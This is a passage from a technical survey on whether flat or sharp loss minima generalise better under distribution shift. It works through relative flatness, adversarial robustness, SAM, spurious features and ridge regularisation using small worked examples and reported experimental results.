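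Multiplying out the bracket gives the middle expression, and factoring out φ(x) gives the last one. The network with its old weights and the changed features therefore gives the same output as a network with weights w + wA and the old features. For example, a layer with weights (3, 1) and features (1, 2) outputs 5. If the first feature grows by 10%, the output is 3 × 1.1 + 2 = 5.3. Raising the first weight by 10% instead also gives 5.3.

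The diagonal entries of A make features stronger or weaker, and the off-diagonal entries mix one feature into another. If the same A applies to every training example and no label changes, the average loss on the changed features is exactly L_S(w + wA). This is the value of the training loss surface at w + wA, whereas shifted data normally have their own loss surface.

### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, used this identity to define a measure of flatness for a single layer. Let w_s be row s of the weight matrix, and let H_{s,s'} be the block of the Hessian that belongs to rows s and s'. The measure is

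$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H_{s,s'}.$$

With a single output, κ equals ‖w‖² Tr H, the quantity in Zou and colleagues' bound. Like adaptive sharpness, it doesn't change when the layer's weights double and its features halve. Petzka and colleagues call κ relative flatness, but "relative sharpness" is a clearer name because a larger κ means a sharper minimum.

Their theorem concerns changes A = δO, where O is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). Such a change moves each example's features in a random direction by a fraction δ of their length. If w is a local minimum of the training loss, and the labels stay constant throughout these small neighbourhoods of the training examples, the loss rises on average by

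$$\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\,\kappa + O(\delta^3).$$

The proof expands L_S(w + δwO) to second order. The first-order term is zero at a minimum of the loss, so only the curvature term remains. A random O keeps the length of each row of w but spreads it evenly over all m directions, which produces the factor 1/m.

We can reuse the earlier example, with features φ = (1, 2), label 2 and squared error. The prediction is now w · φ, so all interpolators have the same Hessian, with a trace of 10, but their relative sharpness differs. The table uses δ = 0.1 for both the average and the worst direction.

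| w | κ | Average rise in loss | Rise in the worst direction | Loss if the second feature is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 40 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 8 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The formula gives the average exactly because the loss in this example has no terms beyond second order. For a linear model with squared error, κ is proportional to ‖w‖², so preferring low κ is the same as applying the usual ridge penalty.

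### What the theorem leaves out

The average is a poor guide to what happens in any particular direction. The model with weights (2, 0) has the highest κ, but it alone of the three still predicts correctly when the second feature is halved. In a model with one output and one training example, the rise in the worst direction is m times the average. That factor is only 2 here, but it would be 512 in a layer with 512 features.

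The condition that labels stay constant is also restrictive. If the true label is always twice the first feature, the model with weights (2, 0) is right however the features change. Its κ is still 40, because κ describes what would happen if the label stayed at 2. Petzka and colleagues show that when labels vary smoothly with the features, the loss can change in proportion to δ, and for small δ this outweighs the δ² term. They consider constant labels reasonable for classification but unrealistic for most regression problems. They also assume that examples with identical features have identical labels. This fails if the only feature a network computes from pictures of birds is "blue background", because birds with different labels can share that background.

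In a simulation with two classes drawn from four clusters of points, κ correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss when the clusters were further apart. The correlation disappeared when nearby points often had different labels. Across 110 minima found by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in many different ways, relative sharpness correlated with the gap more strongly than the trace of the Hessian or the size of the weights did. The test data in both experiments came from the training distribution.

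A real shift may also affect only some examples. For example, the model that predicts 0.1 for every patient can be written as a weight of 0.1 times a feature that equals 1 for everyone. In its data, 90% of patients are younger and have label 0, and 10% are older and have label 1. If the feature falls by 10% for all patients, the loss rises by only 0.0001. If it falls by 10% for the older patients alone, the loss rises by 0.0018, which is 18 times as much. This is because, at a minimum of the loss, the slopes for individual examples cancel only when every example changes in the same way.

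Large shifts are also a problem, because the terms of order δ³ and above may dominate when the features change by as much as their own size. Petzka and colleagues split the test loss into three terms: the training loss, the rise in loss under small feature changes, and a remainder that measures how poorly the neighbourhoods of the training examples represent the test distribution. Flatness limits only the second term. If test examples land far from all the training examples, the added loss appears in the remainder, much as it appeared in the divergence term of the bounds between domains.

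### From features to inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately to make a network fail. The alteration goes in a harmful direction and differs from one input to the next, so the averaged theorem doesn't cover it. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, extended the analysis to such changes and from one layer's features to the raw input. They use a simpler version of κ, equal to ‖w‖² Tr H for any number of outputs. For a single example at the final layer with cross-entropy loss, it is

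$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2 \cdot \sum_{j}\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j) \cdot \lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2,$$

where ŷ_j is the probability that the network gives to class j. With two classes, the middle factor is 0.5 if the network is undecided and about 0.02 if it gives one class 99%. The true label doesn't appear in the formula. If the other factors are equal, a network that gives 99% to the wrong class has the same κ as one that gives 99% to the right class, although its loss is 4.6 instead of 0.01.

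To get from features to inputs, they assume that moving the input by a distance δ moves the features by at most Lδ, and that the features have a length of at least r. The relative change in the features is then at most Lδ/r. For k classes and inputs of length at most 1, their bound on the rise in loss is

$$\frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3 k m L^6}{24 r^3}.$$

Only the first term contains κ, so even a perfectly flat loss guarantees robustness only within a limited distance. If we tolerate a rise of ε in the loss, that distance is (r/L²)(24ε/km)^{1/3}. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.078 if L = 1 and 0.0008 if L = 10. The guarantee therefore depends strongly on the sensitivity of the earlier layers, which κ at the final layer doesn't measure.

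Walter and colleagues don't present the bound as a practical guarantee, and its proof has a gap. The proof omits the slope of the loss because w is at a minimum, but only the average slope over the training examples is zero there. If a network gives an example's correct class a probability of 1 − p, the slope and curvature for that example both shrink in proportion to p, so the slope still matters for small changes.

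One argument for focusing on the final layer applies to networks built from rectifiers. The layers of such a network add no curvature, so if the curvature vanishes at the output, it vanishes in all earlier layers. This doesn't hold for transformers, where the attention mechanism can add curvature.

### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

Walter and colleagues trained four image networks (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then multiplied the final layer's weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. This changes the network's confidence but not the class it predicts, and a larger s gives a lower κ.

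They then altered test images in 25 tiny steps, each in a direction that raised the loss. The loss rose less in flatter networks. With s = 50, it stayed almost constant up to a certain point along the path and then rose sharply. That point was farther from the original image when κ there was lower, although this relation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Even where κ was low, the region of stable loss was too small to prevent misclassification.

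A stronger attack shows that this kind of flatness can be misleading. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, the accuracy of ResNet-18 under attack rose from 0% with s = 1 to 93% with s = 100. But the altered images that had fooled the original network also fooled every scaled one, so scaling had only hidden the weakness. The attack follows the gradient of the loss. If the right class leads by 2 before scaling, it leads by 200 with s = 100, and the gradient is then of the order of e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

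They also tracked κ along the path of the attack on the unscaled network. It rose to a peak where the network changed its answer, then fell to nearly zero while the loss kept growing. The altered images ended up in broad regions of low curvature where the network gave wrong answers with high confidence. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this pattern. On CIFAR-10, κ began to fall around the third of ten steps in all four architectures. On CIFAR-100, even the unaltered images lay in fairly sharp regions. The pattern was less pronounced in language models, probably because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts and the available attacks were weak.

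Walter and colleagues conclude that robustness beyond a small neighbourhood requires the loss to be sharply curved at points away from the data. The formula for κ suggests why. A classifier has to change its answer somewhere between two classes, and at that point its probabilities are nearly even, which makes the middle factor large. A robust network also has this region of high curvature, but further from the data. Adversarial training, the form of DRO that trains on the worst small change to each input, seems to move the region outward. In the 2025 experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had stable regions about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's, although the trace of its Hessian was slightly higher (about 1.0 compared with 0.6).

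For cross-entropy, a low κ at the final layer may mean only that the network is confident. κ may therefore be an unreliable check on shifted data, even though it can be computed without labels.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Stutz, Hein and Schiele reached a more favourable result for flatness by using a different loss. Adversarial training often overfits, in the sense that the loss on altered training images keeps falling while the loss on altered test images starts to rise. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), they ask whether flatness of this adversarial loss goes with better results on test images. They define average-case flatness as

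$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta;w+\nu),y\big)\Big] - \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta;w),y\big),$$

where ν is a random change in the weights, with its size in each layer limited to half that of the layer's weights. The attack starts afresh after every change in the weights, because the old alteration may no longer be the most harmful one.

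Across many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, mostly with ResNet-18, the correlation between flatness and adversarial test loss was 0.85 when flatness was measured with a random weight change and 0.54 when it was measured with the worst one. The table gives some of the results, with errors measured under attack. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that looks for wide valleys, and adversarial weight perturbation applies a SAM-like idea to the adversarial loss.

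| Training method | Test error | Average rise in adversarial loss | Test error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 | 54.6% |
| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 1.28 | 53.0% |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 0.28 | 56.9% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 0.35 | 53.6% |
| Additional unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 48.9% |

Flatter networks usually did better at the end of training, but much of their advantage came from avoiding late overfitting. Stopping the standard method early brought its error within one percentage point of the error for adversarial weight perturbation. This fits the account of Stutz and colleagues, who found that early stopping itself leads to flatter networks. But the ranking of methods depends on more than flatness, since Entropy-SGD gave the flattest network in the table, yet with early stopping it did worse than the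 standard method.

One study warns that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to correlate with adversarial robustness. It also found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian did not correlate with robustness. For the study's standard network, this eigenvalue was 1,990, and rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

### Features from early in training

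So far, the feature extractor φ has stayed fixed. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed it in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, which studies natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. In the first layers of a ResNet-18, the features of clean and corrupted images were most alike early in training and grew less alike later. When Yang, Shi and colleagues froze these layers at different epochs and retrained the rest, freezing earlier led to a flatter loss surface.

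Two training methods build on this. One stops updating the first layers early in training. The other resets them to an earlier state partway through and then trains them with a very low learning rate. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way classified 39.2% of corrupted ImageNet images correctly. Freezing the first layers raised this to 42.5% and resetting them raised it to 43.1%, while SAM reached 39.8%. The gains varied widely between architectures, and accuracy on clean images often fell slightly.

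The results support the methods better than the explanation of why they work. Yang and colleagues tested freezing the first layers of a ResNet-18 at different times, from epoch 0 to epoch 40. Freezing helped at every time tested, and earlier freezing helped slightly more. At epoch 0 these layers still have their random starting weights, so the benefit can't depend entirely on robust features that emerge during early training. Preventing the layers from fitting fine detail may be enough to produce the benefit.

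Their measurements of sharpness during training perturb the inputs, not the weights. The methods may work by reducing L in Walter and colleagues' bound, so that a given corruption changes the features less. SAM acts on the weights, which may be why it helped so little here. Yang and colleagues also caution that preserving early features does not completely solve all forms of distribution shift.

### Different losses and different spaces

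These studies use the word "flat" for different properties.

| Study | Loss | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Petzka and colleagues | Ordinary loss near training examples | One layer's weights, or equivalently its features |
| Walter and colleagues | Ordinary loss at clean and altered images | Final layer's weights (curvature only) |
| Stutz and colleagues | Loss after an attack | All layers' weights, relative to their size |
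| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary loss | Mainly the input |

A model with one weight shows how far these properties can diverge. Its score is wx, the label is positive, and the loss is ln(1 + e^{−wx}). The original input is x = 1, and an attacker can move it to −0.5. The table gives the loss before and after the attack, and how much each loss rises if w changes by 10% in whichever direction increases that loss.

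| w | Ordinary loss | Rise in ordinary loss | Adversarial loss | Rise in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.028 | 0.97 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 | 5.0 | 0.50 |

Both models classify every input identically. Increasing w makes the ordinary loss flatter and the adversarial loss sharper, so a network can be flat by the definition of Petzka and colleagues but sharp by the worst-case measure of Stutz and colleagues. The example also suggests that confidence explains part of the latter measure's 0.54 correlation, since a network less confident in its errors has both a lower adversarial loss and a smaller rise in that loss.

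It also explains how an adversarial example can lie in a "flat" region while the adversarial loss is sharp in this worst-case sense. At a confident error, the loss is nearly linear in the weights but steep. With w = 10 and x = −0.5, for example, the curvature with respect to w is only 0.002, but the slope has magnitude 0.5. The Hessian trace measures only the curvature, while the worst-case measure also includes the slope. The slope largely cancels in the average-case measure because random weight changes go in both directions. The average adversarial loss at w = 9 and w = 11 is only about 0.001 higher than the loss at w = 10.

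## How can a shift make the sharper solution the better one?

The arguments for flat minima assume that the loss surface moves only slightly, that test inputs stay close to training inputs, or that features change in the same way for every example. Under each assumption, the training loss contains information about the effect of the shift. But a shift can also introduce inputs about which the training loss contains no information, and a flat training loss may then mean only that the training data hardly tested the solution.

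A distribution shift can favour the sharper solution in at least three ways, each illustrated below with a small worked example. The examples are invented, not published results. All use half the squared error, ½(f − y)², as the loss, which removes a factor of 2 from the Hessian.

### Directions the training data barely test

In linear regression, f(x) = w · x. If the inputs have mean zero, the Hessian of the training loss is Σ_S, the covariance matrix of the training inputs, whatever the labels and weights are. Weights that miss the best ones by a vector e raise the loss by

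$$\tfrac12\,e^\top \Sigma_S\, e \ \text{ in training}, \qquad \tfrac12\,e^\top \Sigma_T\, e \ \text{ at test},$$

where Σ_T is the covariance matrix of the test inputs.

Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 1 and 0.01 in training, but both have a variance of 1 at test time. An error of 1 in the second weight adds ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 to the training loss but 0.5 to the test loss. The second input hardly varies in training, so the training loss is flat in this direction and the data barely constrain the weight.

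An error of that size is quite likely. With n examples and label noise of variance σ², least squares estimates a weight with an error variance of about σ²/nλ, where λ is the training variance of its input. For n = 100 and σ² = 1, that is 0.01 for the first weight and 1 for the second. If λ̃ᵢ is the test variance of input i, the expected rise in the test loss is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\sum_i \frac{\tilde\lambda_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

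This is 0.01 without a shift and 0.505 with it. Only the ratio of the variances matters, not the curvature itself. If we measured the second input in units a tenth as large, its training variance would be 1 and the flat direction would disappear. But its test variance would be 100, and the expected losses would stay the same.

The example so far compares directions rather than minima. All interpolators of a linear model have the same Hessian on the same data, so none is sharper than another. Comparing minima therefore requires a second training set, such as 100 examples in which both inputs have a variance of 1. Its loss surface is sharper, with a Hessian trace of 2 instead of 1.01, but the expected rise in the test loss is 0.01 instead of 0.505. As with the networks that Fan and colleagues trained on more data, the sharper solution is better because its training data constrain it more tightly.

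### A tilted loss surface

The usual geometric argument, which *ZENITH* (2026) repeats, assumes that the test minimum is equally far from a flat and a sharp training minimum. Suppose instead that the shift gives the test loss the same slope g at both sets of trained weights and leaves the curvature H of each unchanged. As in the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the best nearby weights are then a step of −H⁻¹g away, and moving to them lowers the loss by ½gᵀH⁻¹g. The regret is this extra loss from keeping the trained weights.

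| Regret with a single weight | Curvature 1 | Curvature 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same displacement, d = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Same slope, g = 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The flatter solution has the lower regret if the shift moves the minimum by a fixed distance, and the sharper one does if the shift creates a fixed slope at the old solution. Linear regression with one input shows when each assumption holds. The variance of the input, h, is also the curvature of the loss. If the true coefficient changes by d, the minimum moves by d whatever h is, and the regret is ½hd². If the covariance between input and label changes by g whatever h is, the slope has size g and the regret is g²/(2h). In general, the sharper minimum has the lower regret when g² increases by a smaller factor than the curvature does between the flatter minimum and the sharper one. In the estimate based on the work of Zhang and colleagues,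 g² is proportional to the curvature, so flat and sharp minima have the same regret.

Lower regret does not guarantee lower loss. Suppose both solutions have a test loss of 0.6 at their trained weights, with a slope of 1. Moving the weights could reduce the loss to 0.1 for the flat solution, but only to 0.595 for the sharp one. The two are equally good as trained, but the flat one has more to gain from retraining on shifted data. The sharper solution has the lower test loss only if its lowest nearby loss exceeds the flat one's by less than the difference in regret, which is 0.495 here.

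### Flat because it uses the wrong feature

A difference in the test loss itself can arise when two minima of the same training loss use different features. Take again the model with two measured features,

$$f(x) = u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2, \qquad \beta_i = u_iv_i.$$

Each training example comes from a random number t with mean zero and E[t²] = 1. The features are x₁ = 2t and x₂ = t, and the label is y = t. The model fits every example if 2β₁ + β₂ = 1. Let s be the share of the prediction that comes from x₁, so that β = (s/2, 1 − s).

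At zero loss, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared gradient of the output, Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)E[xᵢ²]. For given β it is lowest when uᵢ and vᵢ are equal in size, and it then equals

$$2\sum_i |\beta_i|\,E[x_i^2] = 4s + 2(1-s).$$

Using only x₁ therefore gives a trace of 4, and using only x₂ gives 2. (The training inputs all lie on one line, so the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals the trace.)

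Suppose that at test time x₂ becomes independent of x₁, with mean zero and variance 1, while y = x₁/2 still holds. The model's error is (1 − s)(x₂ − t). The variance of x₂ − t is 2, so the test loss is (1 − s)². If x₁ had become independent instead, with its variance still 4 and y = x₂, the test loss would be s² by the same calculation.

| Features used | β₁, β₂ | Trace of the Hessian | Trace of the rescaled Hessian | Test loss if x₂ breaks | Test loss if x₁ breaks |
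|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only x₂ | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both equally | ¼, ½ | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only x₁ | ½, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If x₂ breaks, the flattest solution has a loss of 1 and the sharpest has a loss of 0. The break is a covariate shift, because y = x₁/2 holds in both data sets. It is also a severe support mismatch, because all the training inputs lie on the line x₁ = 2x₂ and almost none of the test inputs do.

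The flat solution uses x₂ only because x₂ has the smaller scale. A model that relies on one feature of standard deviation c needs a coefficient of 1/c, and its trace is 2c. If we swap the two scales, so that x₁ = t and x₂ = 2t, the solution that uses x₁ alone becomes the flat one, with a trace of 2. When x₂ breaks, this flat solution has zero loss, while the sharp one has a loss of 1. A feature's scale in the training data determines which solution is flat, but we can't infer from it which feature will keep its relation to the label.

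Adaptive sharpness removes this dependence on scale. The trace of the rescaled Hessian is 2Σβᵢ²E[xᵢ²] = 2[s² + (1 − s)²], so the two one-feature solutions are equally sharp. The flattest solution splits the prediction equally between the features and has a test loss of 0.25 whichever feature breaks. If the two features are equally likely to break, the expected test loss is ½[s² + (1 − s)²], a quarter of the rescaled trace. In this model, then, adaptive flatness is the right criterion when we know nothing about the coming shift. The sharper solution that uses only x₁ has a lower expected loss than the equal split only if x₂ is more than three times as likely to break as x₁.

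### When a search for flatness undoes a good fit

Training data often contain a few examples in which the spurious feature fails. Suppose x₂ is already independent of x₁ in a fraction ε of the training examples, while y = x₁/2 holds in all of them. Then only the solution that uses x₁ alone fits every example, so ERM finds it and has zero loss after the shift.

Suppose we train instead on the average loss under Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ on every weight, which is a simple way to look for flat solutions. In this model the noise adds ρ²/2 times the trace, plus a constant. With a = 2β₁ and b = β₂, both non-negative, the objective becomes

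$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}(a+b-1)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\big[(a-1)^2+b^2\big] + \rho^2(2a+b).$$

Setting both derivatives to zero and subtracting one from the other gives a − b = 1 − ρ²/ε. The table shows the minimum for ρ = 0.1.

| Training examples in which x₂ fails | a (from x₁) | b (from x₂) | Loss when x₂ fails everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
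| 2% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The few exceptions in the training data are enough for ERM to identify the right feature. Training for flatness partly or wholly overrides these exceptions, because the reduction in sharpness outweighs a small training loss on rare examples. If we swap the two scales, both methods use x₁ alone, and their shifted loss is close to zero.

The example favors ERM because there is no label noise and training can run until the fit is exact. On Waterbirds, where about 1% of the training pictures show waterbirds on land, ERM also did badly on that group.

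### Which solutions a sharpness measure rewards

Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed the same kind of model with any number of features. Researchers call it a diagonal linear network, because each feature has its own pair of weights and no connection to the others. The analysis assumes whitened training data, in which the features are uncorrelated and equally large, so that XᵀX = I for the matrix X of training inputs. At zero loss, the Hessian then splits into one block per feature, here up to a constant factor:

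$$\begin{pmatrix} v_i^2 & u_iv_i \\ u_iv_i & u_i^2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{with eigenvalues } u_i^2+v_i^2 \text{ and } 0.$$

The trace is the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all features, while the largest eigenvalue is the largest uᵢ² + vᵢ². Rescaling u and v changes both. To prevent this, we can scale the perturbation of uᵢ by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and that of vᵢ by the inverse. (The paper swaps these two factors, which doesn't match its own Hessian.) Every diagonal entry then becomes |βᵢ|, so average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ| (the L1 norm) and worst-case sharpness to the largest |βᵢ| (the L∞ norm). If the perturbations are instead proportional to the weights themselves, the two measures become the sum of the βᵢ² and the largest βᵢ².

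Which of two solutions is flatter can depend on which of these norms is used. For β = (1, 0), the sum of sizes is 1 and the largest size is 1. For β = (0.6, 0.6), the sum is 1.2 and the largest size is 0.6. So the first solution is flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst case.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 diagonal networks on a task with 200 features, 90% of which were irrelevant, varying the learning rate and the starting weights. The average-case adaptive measure, which rewards solutions that use few features, had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss, better than the plain trace. The average-case and worst-case measures could move in opposite directions across the networks. The test data had no shift, so the experiment doesn't show which measure better predicts test loss under a shift.

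The whitening assumption, XᵀX = I, cannot hold with fewer examples than features, and when it does hold, at most one β can fit the training data. The formulas therefore show how each measure depends on β, but under that assumption there are no interpolators with different functions to choose between. The example with x₁ = 2t and x₂ = t does have such interpolators, because its features are perfectly correlated. There the measure that led to the L1 norm becomes 2Σ|βᵢ|E[xᵢ²], which is again 2, 3 and 4 for the three solutions in the table. Its flattest solution uses only x₂ and has a loss of 1 when x₂ breaks, while the flattest solution under elementwise scaling has a loss of 0.25. Rescaling the weights changes neither measure, so removing sensitivity to rescaling doesn't determine which solution counts as flat.

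### What SAM does with two features

SAM approximates a search for flat solutions, and the features it uses depend on the path it takes. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied diagonal networks trained on a single positive example, x = (1, 2), with the logistic loss. Gradient descent comes to rely on the larger input. SAM in its usual form relies on the smaller input first and gradually shifts to the larger one. If training continues forever and the loss goes to zero, SAM reaches the same solution as gradient descent. SAM relies on the smaller input early because it divides the gradient by its length, which amplifies the smaller input while the weights are small.

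A variant that moves every weight by the same amount ρ can keep relying on the smaller input permanently. Moon and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer network whose layers start from the same positive weights, a feature's coefficient shrinks to zero if its weights start below ρ and grows exponentially if they start above it. If ρ = 1 and the weights start at 1.1 on the smaller input and 0.9 on the larger one, the trained model uses only the smaller input. The proof treats training as a continuous flow, but simulations with ordinary steps gave similar paths.

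In the example with x₁ and x₂, plain flatness also favours the smaller input. If a shift made that input unreliable, a SAM run that stopped early could do worse than gradient descent. Moon and colleagues did not test a shift. Also, with the logistic loss there is no minimum at finite weights, so there are no minima whose sharpness can be compared.

Experiments on images suggest that SAM comes closer to the shared solution. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) trained networks on data in which two attributes each predicted the label. They then fitted a new final layer for each attribute, using data in which the two were unrelated. On CelebA, the error for the harder-to-learn attribute fell from 20.9% with SGD to 15.1% with SAM. On Waterbirds, it fell from 21.8% to 19.7%, and the error for the easier attribute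 fell from 11.7% to 7.8%.

These figures show that SAM's features contain more information about both attributes, but not that SAM's own classifier uses both equally, because Springer and colleagues replaced its final layer. The researchers attribute the benefit to SAM's update steps rather than to flatness. The steps give training examples more equal influence and slow the learning of features that the network has already learned well, which lets it learn other features.

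### When the best ridge penalty is negative

In linear models, there is a related result about regularisation. Ridge regression minimises ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖² over the coefficients b. With p features and n examples, where p > n, letting the penalty λ fall to zero gives the interpolator with the smallest coefficients. The solution can also be written as

$$\hat\beta = X^\top\big(XX^\top/n + \lambda I\big)^{-1} y/n,$$

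which still makes sense for moderately negative λ and then enlarges the coefficients. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, worked out when the best λ is negative, in the limit where n and p grow in proportion.

With fewer features than examples, they prove that the best penalty is never negative under a covariate shift. With more features than examples it can be. Suppose the training features are uncorrelated and equally large, and there is no label noise. The best λ is negative if

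$$\frac{\beta^\top\Sigma_T\,\beta}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2} > \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_T}{p},$$

where β now stands for the true coefficients. The condition requires the test inputs to vary more than average along the direction that determines the label. Label noise raises the threshold.

A numerical example using their formula for the expected error shows why. Suppose there are twice as many features as examples and ‖β‖ = 1. The smallest interpolator recovers half of β on average and adds scattered errors in other directions. If all test variances are 1, the missing half and the scatter each contribute 0.25 to the squared error, and no penalty (λ = 0) is best. If the test variance along β rises to 5, the missing half contributes 1.25 and the total is 1.5. A penalty of about −0.14 then recovers 62% of β, which cuts the error from the missing part to 0.74 and raises the error from the scatter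 to 0.46, for a total of 1.20. Patil and colleagues describe the negative penalty as subtracting some of the regularisation that the interpolator already contains.

The effect of a shift depends on its direction. If the true coefficients are equally likely to point in any direction, the best penalty is p/n divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the test covariance is, so a covariate shift gives no reason to regularise less.

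A change in the true coefficients can make the best ridge penalty λ negative even with fewer features than examples. If the features are uncorrelated and equally large, and label noise is negligible, this happens when the new coefficients extend further along the old direction than the old ones did, for example if they double. It doesn't happen when the coefficients rotate without growing. This agrees with the ridge experiment of Zou and colleagues, where the coefficients rotated and a larger penalty helped.

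Patil and colleagues also used ridge regression to predict the values of MNIST digits, and removed some digits from the test data. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits, 0.48 without the fours, 0 without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos as well. Their table gives 1.44 when the ones are also removed, but its caption describes a penalty that becomes more negative, so the table probably omits a minus sign.

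This result concerns how strongly to regularise and doesn't prove that sharp minima are better. The unpenalised loss has the same Hessian for every λ. With more features than examples, a negative penalty gives the penalised loss negative curvature in directions in which the training data don't vary, so the solution is a saddle point rather than a minimum. The closest link to flatness is relative sharpness, which grows with the size of the coefficients, so a negative penalty selects a sharper model by that measure.

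### Shifts that help and shifts that harm

A shift doesn't always raise the error. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) studies the same smallest interpolator with noisy labels. The interpolator's excess error is its error beyond that of the best possible coefficients. The paper calls a shift beneficial if this excess error is lower on the test distribution than on the training distribution, and malignant if it is higher.

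They divide the directions of the input into k signal directions with large variance and a long tail of directions with small variance. Suppose the shift multiplies the variances of the signal directions by a and those of the tail by c. Up to constants, the part of the excess error that comes from label noise is

$$\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R} \ \text{ without the shift}, \qquad a\,\frac{k}{n}+c\,\frac{n}{R} \ \text{ with it}.$$

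R is the effective number of tail directions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. The k/n term comes from the ratios of test to training variance in the signal directions, as in the least-squares example with variances of 1 and 0.01.

With n = 1,000, k = 10, a = 2 and c = 0.1, the signal directions vary more at test time than in training, and the tail varies less.

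| Effective tail directions | Without the shift | With the shift | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.03 | Beneficial |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.020 | Malignant |

With the shorter tail, most of the noise ends up in tail directions, and the shift makes those directions matter less. With the longer tail, the tail noise is already spread so thinly that only the signal directions matter.

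A long tail therefore makes flat directions much less dangerous than in the two-input example, because the interpolator spreads its errors over many of them and no single coefficient is far from its true value. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for ridge regression. If the signal directions still dominate in the test data and the tail as a whole is not much larger than in training, the error can keep shrinking at the same rate as without a shift, regardless of how the test variance is distributed within the tail.

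Mallinar and colleagues tested the idea on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced their variance, and a linear interpolator classified them more accurately than the originals. Adding noise increased the variance in the tail and lowered accuracy. Three-layer networks on artificial data behaved the same way when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. With fewer dimensions, the usual situation in deep learning, both kinds of shift raised the error, though the malignant ones raised it more. ResNets on CIFAR-10 showed this second pattern.

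A beneficial shift doesn't favour sharp minima either. Mallinar and colleagues compare one interpolator on two distributions, not two interpolators on one.

### When the preference reverses

The sharper of two solutions can do better on shifted data only if the two compute different functions, which rules out rescaled versions of the same model. The test data must also contain inputs on which the functions disagree. If both solutions interpolate the training data, they can disagree only on inputs outside the training set, and large disagreements are most likely along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary.

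The flatter solution must then be wrong on those inputs. With plain sharpness, this can happen when the stable feature has the larger scale in training. With elementwise adaptive sharpness, it can happen when the flattest solution bases its prediction on several features and one of them stops being predictive after the shift. It may also happen when the correct function is sharp. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found in experiments on artificial classification tasks that tighter decision boundaries could increase sharpness even in networks that generalised perfectly.

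The sharper solution is better overall only if shifted inputs are common enough to outweigh any advantage the flatter solution has on ordinary data. If the flatter solution's loss is 0.02 lower on ordinary inputs and 1 higher on shifted ones, the sharper solution is better once shifted inputs make up about 2% of the test data. If the flatter solution has no advantage on ordinary data, as in the noise-free example with two features, even one shifted input is enough.

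Finally, the shift must favour a particular direction or feature. When each feature was equally likely to break, the adaptively flattest solution had the lowest expected loss, and when the true coefficients could point anywhere, the best ridge penalty did not depend on the shift. You can't tell from the training loss which feature will break, so choosing the sharper solution in advance requires other information, such as data from several sources or knowledge of what causes the label. Pretraining on much broader data may also provide this information, which may be one reason sharper versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, did better on some shifted data.

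## Do methods that seek flat minima do better under shift?

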